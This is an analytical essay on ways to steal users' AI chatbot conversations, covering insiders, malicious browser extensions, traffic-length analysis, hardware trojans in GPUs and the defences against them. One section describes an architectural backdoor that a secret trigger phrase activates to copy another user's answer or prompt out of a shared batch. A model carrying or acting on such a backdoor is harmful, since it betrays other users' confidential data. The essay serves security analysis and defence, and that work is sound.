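An insider can choose whose chats to take. The clearest case of a state using an insider this way comes from social media. US prosecutors said that in 2015 a Twitter engineer secretly working for Saudi Arabia looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts. The engineer had to flee, and a jury later convicted another former employee of acting as a Saudi agent in return for a watch and payments worth roughly $240,000. Recruiting insiders this way costs far less than a chip operation, but they can be exposed.

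A spy might not need to recruit anyone. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the Dragos findings, describes marketplaces that pass each request to the cheapest seller. The sellers can open their request logs and keep customers' prompts. The sellers Dragos traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. An intelligence service could become a seller and undercut the others. It would reach only customers who choose the lowest price, but some of them presumably have confidential information.

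### Taking it from the user's end

A browser decrypts the conversation to display it, so an extension with permission to read the page can copy both the prompts and the responses. In December 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free privacy extension with more than six million users, had been collecting conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. The publisher had added the collection code in an update that July, and browsers install such updates automatically. Koi found the same code in several of the publisher's other extensions, bringing the total to more than eight million users.

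No trojan described so far could collect this much data. The extension can read the whole conversation, in order, on the user's computer and send it out over the internet. Anyone who examines the code can find the theft, but in this case finding it took about five months. The method doesn't work on phone apps, software that calls a model directly, or office computers where the employer blocks extensions.

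An eavesdropper on the network gets much less. Encryption hides the content of a message but not its length. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, and each encrypted piece is longer than the original by a fixed amount. Anyone who monitors the connection can therefore record the length of each piece and the pauses between pieces.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this sequence reveals a conversation's topic. They sent 28 models 100 wordings of a question about the legality of money laundering, 100 times each, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations and tested them on wordings not used in training.

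The researchers scored the classifiers on precision (the share of flagged conversations that are really about the topic) and recall (the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags). On a combined measure of the two, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models.

Real traffic contains far fewer questions about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or projected the results to one such conversation among 10,000 others. They estimated that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the target conversations with 100% precision for 17 models, and half of them for eight models.

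That projection rests on a small test. Four models had a precision of just 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what a single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions would produce:

0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,340) ≈ 10.5%.

The "100%" apparently means no false alarms in roughly 2,340 tries. A test of that size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, an eavesdropper who found a fifth of the target conversations would flag about 50 wrong conversations for every right one. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading their projections conservatively.

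OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, after the researchers had collected their data. Some other providers declined or didn't reply. One fix adds random text to each piece to disguise its length. In a test on a Microsoft-hosted model, it lowered the combined score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or still think that exploiting the remaining weakness is probably not practical with current techniques.

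Even a perfect classifier would reveal only a conversation's topic, not what the lawyer's contract says. But the topic might tell a government which of its citizens to investigate by other means. A state can monitor its own networks cheaply, and users would have almost no way of noticing.

### A model that gives one user another user's answer

A spy could also tamper with the model that a provider installs. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*. They changed a few operations in the model's design, and the model worked normally until an attacker sent a prompt that began with a secret phrase. It then copied data from another user's place in the batch to the attacker's, so the attacker received that user's answer.

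The stolen text arrives as an ordinary reply to an ordinary customer, so the spy doesn't need a covert channel or a receiver near the building. Limits on outgoing traffic wouldn't stop the leak, since the stolen text replaces a reply the provider was going to send anyway.

Copying the answer always works once the phrase activates the backdoor, but it doesn't reveal the prompt. To get the prompt, the spy needs the altered model to repeat the victim's question in its output. Küchler and colleagues tested this on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. With the best layer and one wording, it worked for 88% to 100% of test texts, compared with 5% to 8% for the unaltered models. Repeating the question changes the victim's own answer, so the victim might notice.

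The spy can't choose the victim, because the server decides which requests share a batch. The spy also has to get a provider to use the altered model. Küchler and colleagues consider this most likely when a third party converts a public model to another format or hosts a modified version. Code reviews at leading AI companies might deter an employee from planting an altered model.

A provider can check for the backdoor before installing a model. Küchler and colleagues wrote a program that traces which users' inputs can affect each output, and it took less than half an hour even for the most complex models they analysed. Of 1,680 public model files, they proved 361 free of leaks between users and found leaks in 269. Those leaks came from a rounding step that calculates its range across the whole batch, so they were apparently accidental and may be hard to exploit. The program could not determine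 whether the remaining files leak.

| Route | What the spy gets | Main cost | How it might come to light | Who is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal order | Stored history of chosen people | Legal work | The provider knows at once | Customers of providers beyond the state's power; unstored chats |
| Breach or exposed storage | Chats in bulk | Skilled intruders, or only a search | Security monitoring; planted keys | Isolated networks |
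| Insider | Chosen people's chats | Recruitment and payment | Access records; a confession | Customers whose chats staff can't read |
| Browser extension | Whole conversations | Making or buying a popular extension | Someone examines the code | App users; locked-down computers |
| Traffic analysis | Sometimes the topic | Access to a network | Very unlikely to | Internal networks; well-disguised traffic |
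| Tampered model | Answers, and sometimes prompts, from strangers | Getting a provider to install it | A check of the model | Customers who share no batch with the spy |
| Trojan | A sample of requests through some chips | Years of work and access to a chip's design or manufacture | Inspection of the chip or its signals | Sites from which no signal can escape |

### What a trojan would cost

The designer of a trojan has to guess what people will use the chip for. NVIDIA announced its H100 in March 2022 and began shipping it that autumn. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and vLLM, the serving software described earlier, followed in June 2023. A spy who wanted to capture chatbot conversations with a circuit in the H100 would have had to design the circuit before either was released.

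An attacker who works through software can wait until the target is using that software. Smith and Ingram describe a late-2022 attack in which someone uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python software, with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework. The standard installer gave that index priority, so developers who installed a test version of PyTorch could get the malicious package. It sent out usernames, system settings and files from the developers' home directories. The attacker didn't need access to a factory, and could have uploaded a corrected version the same day if the first had failed.

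A mistake in silicon is much harder to fix. In 2024 NVIDIA had to change a photomask for its Blackwell chips because a design flaw reduced the share of usable chips. NVIDIA could work openly with its manufacturer, but a spy whose trojan failed would need to make a second secret change, and could probably do so only in a later version of the chip. Legitimate engineers might also break a working trojan by accident when they revised the circuits around it.

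The spy would need people with access to a guarded chip design or factory, probably more than one, because the circuit has to find token numbers, store them and send them out. Someone would also have to test the circuit without access to a finished chip. A recruit with that much access might be more useful for stealing the chip designs.

Putting the trojan in the design also makes discovery more likely. Suppose a company sells three million accelerators of one type and the target owns 300. The trojan would be in all 300, but also in 2,999,700 chips that belong to others. A spy could limit this exposure by swapping chips during packaging instead, but would then have to know which packages were going to the target.

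If a provider discovers an ordinary breach, it can fix the vulnerability, and the spy can move on to another provider. Only a few organisations could plant a trojan in a leading accelerator, so investigators who found one would have few suspects. Buyers in every country would also have reason to distrust the manufacturer. NVIDIA's data-centre business brought in about $115 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, so the American or Taiwanese government would be risking one of its country's most valuable industries. China would have less to lose commercially, since the damage would fall on a foreign competitor, but it also has less access to the design and the factories.

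A trojan in a chip could keep leaking data for as long as the chip stays in service, because software updates and changed passwords wouldn't remove it. But one chip sending the spy 780 requests a day would take five years to deliver 1.4 million. An intruder who could copy everything on the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied would get that many in about two hours. The trojan's persistence is therefore worth little to a spy whose ordinary intrusions keep succeeding.

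### Where the easier routes fail

Isolated government networks are the most obvious remaining target. A foreign state can't serve a legal order on them, and a browser extension would have no connection to send data through. But their chips come from an outside supplier, so a trojan could arrive inside them.

The spy would still need an accomplice to get the data out, and an accomplice with access to the system could usually copy documents directly, without the chip. The trojan would help only if the accomplice could get near the machines but not log in, as a cooling technician might, and the strictest sites guard against such people. The objection that data is hardest to retrieve where a trojan would be most useful is therefore mostly right for these networks.

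Customers whose chats are never stored are easier to reach, because their requests usually go through ordinary data centres with internet connections. Those connections would give a trojan more ways to send data out, but they would help an intruder too, and the Dragos findings show that intruders have already taken requests marked for zero retention. A zero-retention agreement protects customers from orders to hand over old chats and from exposed storage, but an intruder inside the server can still copy each request as it arrives. A trojan might still appeal to a spy who wanted access for years if the provider's software security was unusually good.

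The case for using a trojan is strongest when the provider uses confidential computing, because this blocks easier routes. Neither the provider's staff nor an intruder in the ordinary server software can read the prompts, and an order to the provider would produce nothing readable. A trojan in the GPU could read them because the GPU is inside the protected area. The machine may also be in an ordinary building, without the shielding of a secret network. A spy who had separately broken into the server might be able to collect what the trojan leaked, but this would require two difficult operations, each useless without the other.

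Even when confidential computing is in use, a spy may have an easier route than a chip. Küchler and colleagues point out that a tampered model might bypass this protection when it processes several parties' requests in one batch. A customer can avoid that by verifying the model and not sharing the machine. A hardware trojan is therefore most useful against a customer who runs a verified model on dedicated confidential hardware, in a data centre that is still connected to the outside world.

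Such a customer's staff still type their prompts on laptops and read the answers on a screen. If the lawyer works there, a spy who can infect their laptop can read the contract without a trojan in the GPU. A chip trojan becomes more attractive when the customer guards thousands of laptops well and sends all their requests to the same few servers.

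## What can a chip buyer or AI provider do about it?

A company that guards its laptops and runs its own servers still has to trust the chips inside them. It can't scan a GPU for a trojan the way it scans a laptop for malware, because the trojan is part of the circuit rather than a file, and NVIDIA doesn't give customers the design. NVIDIA can check the design before manufacture, but that would miss anything a factory changed afterwards. Customers also have no easy way to tell how thoroughly NVIDIA checked, or whether someone inside the company planted a trojan.

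### Searching the design

Ordinary testing feeds a circuit many inputs and checks the outputs. Formal verification uses mathematics to check a rule for every possible input, and produces an example if the circuit can break it. Chen and colleagues, whose trojans did not activate during a week of random images, used a commercial formal tool to look for the one that leaked weights. Their rule was that data from the weight memory could reach the circuit's output only through the part that does the arithmetic. The tool found and displayed a path that broke the rule. The trojan's rare trigger did not hide it, because the tool examines paths that no test has activated.

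A similar rule for users' prompts would be harder to write. Weights should never leave the chip, but a chatbot's answer depends on the prompt, so the chip needs some path from prompt to output. In a GPU, software also decides where most data goes, so the hardware has to allow many routes. An engineer could require that token numbers never reach a circuit that has no use for them, but would have to identify that circuit first. A trojan that sends data by varying the chip's power draw might not connect to any output.

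Chen and colleagues also checked only a tiny circuit. The time and memory that formal tools need rise steeply as a design grows, so engineers usually apply them to one block of a large chip at a time.

*A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (2023) describes a check that compares two runs of the same circuit, so it needs no trusted copy of the design. In a "non-interfering" accelerator, earlier jobs can't affect later ones, so if the same input gives different behaviour after different earlier jobs, the circuit may contain a hidden trigger. Encryption chips usually fit that description, but chips that run language models fit it less well because the KV cache lets earlier tokens affect later ones. The check might also miss a trojan that copies every prompt from the start, since it could behave the same way in both runs.

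AI can help engineers think of rules and write tests. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* surveys these methods and tries them on NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design. An automated workflow examined one module, which passes configuration commands to other parts of the chip. It listed what needed protection, suggested that the module might not check who had sent a command, and wrote 31 test commands. Thirty reached other parts of the chip without any check, and the other went to an unused address.

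The workflow had found a missing lock rather than a trojan, and the researchers say the missing lock matters only if someone untrusted can reach the module. The study gives no detection rate because nobody had planted a trojan. It does show that AI can do much of the tedious work on a real accelerator design, at least for someone who has the source code.

### Changes after the last check

A design goes through several conversions on its way to the factory, and an attacker can alter it after the engineers have finished checking it. *FINN-Tro* demonstrates this with FINN, an open-source program that turns a trained neural network into a circuit for an FPGA. The attacker changes FINN so that it adds the trojan when it generates the hardware code. The model and its weights stay the same, so checking only those won't reveal the trojan.

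FINN can also simulate the hardware it generates, but it tests a single input and resets the circuit each time. The trojan counts inputs and acts on the fifth, so its count never gets past one during these checks.

A longer test would have caught this trojan. Its most damaging version cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 93% to 10%, which anyone who ran a few dozen images on the finished board would notice. But an attacker could set the counter much higher, and a trojan that only copies data wouldn't need a counter, because it leaves the answers correct. To catch a late change, the manufacturer has to check the exact file sent to the factory, then compare that file with the chip that comes back.

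Designers can also try to leave no room in the layout for an attacker to add circuitry. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports an exercise in which four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, hardened layouts for a 7-nanometre process while three attackers looked for ways to insert trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

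### Comparing the chip with its layout

An inspector who has a chip's layout can compare it with photographs of the finished chip. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, tested this on four chips with 3.4 million logic cells (the small building blocks of a digital circuit). One team added or replaced cells in 40 places in the design files, so that the files no longer matched the chips. The other team removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare the images with the files.

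The second team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features. The software also flagged 517 unaltered cells, or about one in 6,600, and people would have to examine each by eye.

The team found every added cell, which is encouraging because a trojan that stores token numbers and sends them out would need added cells. Replaced cells are harder to detect. Dorschel and colleagues developed a better comparison method that finds all 40 changes in the same images, but they also found five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometre chip that the method cannot distinguish. In most of these pairs, the two cells do opposite things, such as passing a signal on and inverting it. Two swaps of this kind were enough to disable the access checks in a small processor. A few inverted signals seem unlikely to copy conversations out of a GPU,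 unless one of them left an existing debugging circuit switched on.

Designers can remove this hiding place by not using the types of cell involved. When Dorschel and colleagues redesigned the 28-nanometre processor without those nine types, its area grew by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would not look like any cell in the legitimate design.

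The bigger obstacle is the size of a GPU. Puschner and colleagues needed 23 to 53 hours of microscope time per chip to image only one to two square millimetres of each, and an H100 measures about 814 square millimetres. At the rates for their 28-nanometre chip, imaging a whole H100 would take one microscope about three and a half years, and the software would wrongly flag some 300,000 cells. Both figures would probably be worse in practice because the H100's features are much smaller. A government could split the work among many microscopes and many copies of the chip, but an ordinary customer couldn't, and wouldn't have the chip's layout either.

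A customer without the layout could compare chips with each other. This might reveal a chip that someone had swapped, but it wouldn't reveal a trojan that was present in every copy.

The inspection also destroys the chip. This matters little if the trojan is in the design or the masks, because every chip made from them will have it. It matters much more if the spy has swapped a few chips in one order. Suppose ten of a customer's 300 GPUs have a trojan, and the customer inspects five. Even if the inspection never misses a trojan, the customer has only a 16% chance of finding one.

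### Measuring power and radio emissions

Electrical tests are cheaper and leave the chip intact. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) write in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* that forensic inspection takes days to weeks per device, so companies inspect only small samples and give the rest quick functional tests. They propose measuring the power each device draws during a standard task and flagging any that differ from known good ones. They designed the method for microcontrollers, the small processors in everyday equipment.

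Senevirathne and Rezaei (2026), in *PATCH-FFT*, tested a similar idea with eight trojans that leak encryption keys. They measured the power use of an FPGA performing encryption, broke each measurement into its frequencies, and trained a neural network to recognise the pattern each trojan leaves. The network was right 92.3% of the time for active trojans and 89.6% for dormant ones. The active figure matters more for a trojan that collects conversations continuously. Trojans with a constantly running circuit stood out clearly, but the network was right only 77% of the time for the hardest trojan while it was dormant.

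These numbers would not apply to a delivery of GPUs. Senevirathne and Rezaei trained a separate network for each trojan using examples of that trojan, which a buyer wouldn't have. The measurements for each trojan came from a single FPGA, so they didn't include the ordinary differences between one chip and the next. When the researchers simulated large differences, accuracy for dormant trojans fell to 80.4%.

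The accuracy figures also combine missed trojans with false alarms. If 7.7% of clean chips raised an alarm, screening 10,000 of them would leave a buyer with 770 suspects and no quick way to clear them. The trojans in these tests were also a noticeable part of a small circuit. A data-centre GPU draws hundreds of watts, and its power use varies with the workload, so a small trojan's share of that power would be much harder to detect.

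*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) describes a way to detect trojans from a chip's electromagnetic emissions without a known good chip for comparison. For four trojans in encryption circuits, the method distinguished clean operation from operation with an active trojan. But this kind of method might miss a trojan that never switches off, because there would be no clean operation to compare against.

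*Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain* describes sensors built into the chip that correctly identified every device as clean or infected in a test with one trojan. The chip's designer has to include the sensors, so they are more useful to a manufacturer that distrusts its factory than to a customer that distrusts the manufacturer.

| Method | Result in tests | False alarms | What the inspector needs |
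|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification (Chen and colleagues) | Every trojan, in a small circuit | No rate given | The design's source code and a suitable rule |
| Imaging (Puschner and colleagues) | 37 of 40 altered cells | 517 in 3.4 million cells | The layout, an electron microscope and a chip to destroy |
| Power measurement (Senevirathne and Rezaei) | 92.3% accuracy for active trojans, 89.6% for dormant ones | Included in the accuracy figures | Measurements with and without the trojan, for training |
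| Built-in sensors (*Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*) | Every infected device, for one trojan | None | The designer's cooperation |

A buyer of finished GPUs usually has only the chip and doesn't know its design, which is the evidence a laboratory would least like to work from. Unless a very large customer can make access to the design a condition of its order, the manufacturer has to do most of the checking for trojans.

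### Why confidential computing has to trust the chip

Confidential computing relies on attestation, a procedure by which a chip proves what it is and what software it is running. In outline, attestation works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded.
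3. The customer's software sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprint, so nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.
4. The customer's software checks the signature against the certificate, and the fingerprint against a list from the manufacturer. If both match, the two sides agree on an encryption key, and the customer sends its prompts under that key.

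The hardware also encrypts data before writing it to memory outside the protected area, and keeps the key inside, so an operator who copies that memory or taps the wires gets only encrypted data. If the operator replaces the firmware, the fingerprint changes and the customer's software refuses to send anything. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), customers can use attestation to verify that even a cloud provider's administrators have no special access to their data.

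A GPU with a trojan would pass every step, because it has the genuine key and runs the genuine firmware, and the fingerprint covers the firmware, not the transistors. The customer's software would then send prompts to the GPU, which would decrypt them as usual. Both the certificate and the list of good fingerprints come from the manufacturer, so the customer is relying on the manufacturer to vouch for the GPU even if the manufacturer planted the trojan or missed it.

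The protected area can also be larger than a customer expects. Modern accelerators have stacks of memory in the same package as the processor, and Lee and colleagues note that some GPU security designs treat this memory as trusted because the connection is hard to tap. But other companies often make the memory chips, and a trojan in one of these chips might be able to read unencrypted data even if the GPU were clean.

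Attestation helps against counterfeits, because a fake chip wouldn't have a genuine key. A spy would have to alter a real chip or add something to its package. Confidential computing can also restrict how data enters and leaves the protected area. If the server's main processor came from another manufacturer and blocked any unexpected traffic from the GPU, a trojan would have to leak data another way, such as through a radio signal or changes in power draw.

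### Computing on data the chip can't read

A provider could hide prompts from a trojan in the GPU only if the GPU never decrypted them. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a GPU compute on encrypted data, but it is far too slow for a chatbot.

In secure multiparty computation, several servers each hold a piece of the data that is meaningless on its own. Suppose the secret is 42 and the servers count modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of any sum. The user's computer could send 17 to the first server, 60 to the second and 65 to the third. The pieces add up to 142, which leaves 42, but any single piece could come from any secret number. The servers can add secret numbers without talking to each other, but to multiply them they have to exchange messages, and a language model needs billions of multiplications for every token.

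PUMA, a system of this kind that runs on three servers, took about five minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B, its developers reported in 2023. Answers on the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied averaged 410 tokens, which would take about 34 hours at that speed. LLaMA-7B is also far smaller than the models providers serve today. Newer systems may be faster, but they would need to be thousands of times faster than PUMA for a user to hold a conversation with the model.

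The servers would also need different chips. If all three used the same model of GPU and the trojan was in its design, the spy could collect all the pieces and add them up.

Luo and colleagues designed a much cheaper method, KV-Cloak, to protect the KV cache when a provider moves it out of the GPU to save space. The stored keys for a block of 16 tokens form a matrix K, with one row for each token. KV-Cloak stores a scrambled version:

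K′ = S P (K + A) M

S and M are secret matrices that mix up the rows and columns. P shuffles the rows in a new random order for each block. A adds large secret values. The software later uses these values to work out the shuffled order, so it doesn't have to store P. The software never needs to restore the original order, because each key already encodes its token's position.

With KV-Cloak, the text recovered by Luo and colleagues' best attack was no more similar to the original than random text, with a similarity of only about 0.05. The model's test scores barely changed, and the scrambling added only 0.45% to prefill time. Standard AES encryption took 88% as long as prefill, although Luo and colleagues tested a simple version and an optimised one would be faster.

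The security of the smallest block size looks less certain. Luo and colleagues estimate that an attacker who can submit chosen prompts needs on the order of

(b²d + bd²) × b!

steps to find the secret matrices, where b is the number of tokens in a block and d is the length of each key. They consider this infeasible. But with b = 16 and d = 128, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁸ steps. A modern accelerator can do roughly 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so if each step took one operation, it would finish in under two hours. The formula is only a rough guide, and a step could take many operations. With blocks of 32 tokens, it gives about 10⁴¹ steps, which would be out of anyone's reach.

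KV-Cloak wouldn't stop a trojan in the GPU from reading conversations, whatever the block size, because the GPU has to unscramble the cache before using it and also receives the token numbers. Luo and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see activations inside the GPU and that the secret matrices stay in protected hardware. KV-Cloak could still protect conversations from a trojan in a disk or network card that stores or carries the cache.

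### Giving the trojan less to take

A customer who can't find the trojan or hide data from it can still limit what the chip receives. Software on the customer's side could replace names in each prompt with placeholders, such as "Company A" for the lawyer's client, and put the names back in the answer. A spy who got the contract would then have its terms but might not know whose contract it was.

Placeholders would do more against a trojan that selects requests by content. In the earlier example of an organisation with 1,000 employees, keeping its name away from the chip would reduce the organisation's captured requests from about 190 a day to the two or three that random sampling yields. But the software that inserts the placeholders has to recognise names reliably, and some tasks don't work without the real details.

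Access keys are easier to keep off the chip. An AI agent can write a command with a placeholder where the key belongs, and ordinary software can insert the real key when it runs the command. The software also has to remove any keys from the tools' output, or the keys will reach the chip in the next prompt.

Dedicated hardware for sensitive work is a common precaution that protects a customer from other users of the same machine. It can make a trojan more harmful, though, because every request the trojan steals then belongs to that customer. Dedicated hardware therefore makes most sense when it is also physically isolated, which keeps stolen data from reaching anyone.

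Buying from several manufacturers limits the damage from any one of them, but makes it more likely that at least one has shipped a trojan. Suppose each manufacturer has a 1% chance of having done so, independently of the others. A customer with one supplier has a 1% chance of exposing all its work, while a customer who divides the work equally between two has about a 2% chance of exposing half. The average loss is the same, but the chance of exposing all the work falls to one in 10,000. Running each request on both kinds of chip and comparing the answers would catch a trojan that alters results, but would expose all the work to a spying trojan in either chip.

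A second supplier might be more useful if its chips ran part of the same model. A provider could run the first and last stages of a pipeline on one manufacturer's chips and the middle stages on another's. A trojan in the middle chips could then steal only the hidden states, which are much bulkier than text. This would make spying harder but not impossible, because a well-designed trojan might compress the hidden states before sending them. The chips at either end would still have the text, but the provider could concentrate its inspections on those few chips. No one appears to have tested this as a defence.

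Physical isolation is the only one of these measures that can work even if the customer knows nothing about the chip, because it stops the data from getting out and doesn't depend on finding the trojan. But a provider can't use it for a public chatbot, and a cap on outgoing traffic is a poor substitute because short conversations are small enough to leak without exceeding the cap.

Deleting data sooner doesn't help, because the trojan copies a prompt as the chip processes it. Clearing the KV cache sooner could even help the spy slightly, because the chip would have to process earlier messages again.

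### What AI security agendas recommend

Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts in industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI assets first in importance, confidential computing fourth, and a "secure weight module" eighth. Neither confidential computing nor the secure weight module made a second list of the ten most cost-effective measures. Neither list includes the chip supply chain as a separate priority, although the agenda mentions supply-chain compromise as one way to steal weights.

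The agenda is mostly about protecting model weights, but it also gives some attention to users. Its chapter on confidential computing recommends encrypting incoming prompts and outgoing answers, partly because companies and governments are beginning to demand this before they share sensitive work. Those measures protect users from the operator, but they still depend on the chip being free of trojans. RAND's design for highly secure inference data centres goes further for users because its isolation also covers the data they send and receive.

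The secure weight module would be a tamper-resistant device that stores a model's weights and does all the computation on them. Gekker and colleagues suggest one memory area for weights and another for inputs, intermediate values and outputs, with fixed connections that stop weights from leaking into the second area. Users' data would sit in this second area, from which outputs leave the module. They also propose limiting the detail in the model's outputs, to make it harder to reconstruct the weights from them. None of these measures would stop a trojan in the module from copying a prompt.

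Still, some features of the module could help users. It would perform only the operations that inference needs, so engineers could check its design more thoroughly than a general-purpose GPU's. A separate monitor would confirm that the chip was executing only valid operations, though it might not detect a circuit that copied data alongside them. The module's manufacturer could also plant a trojan. Gekker and colleagues expect a complete version to be several years away.
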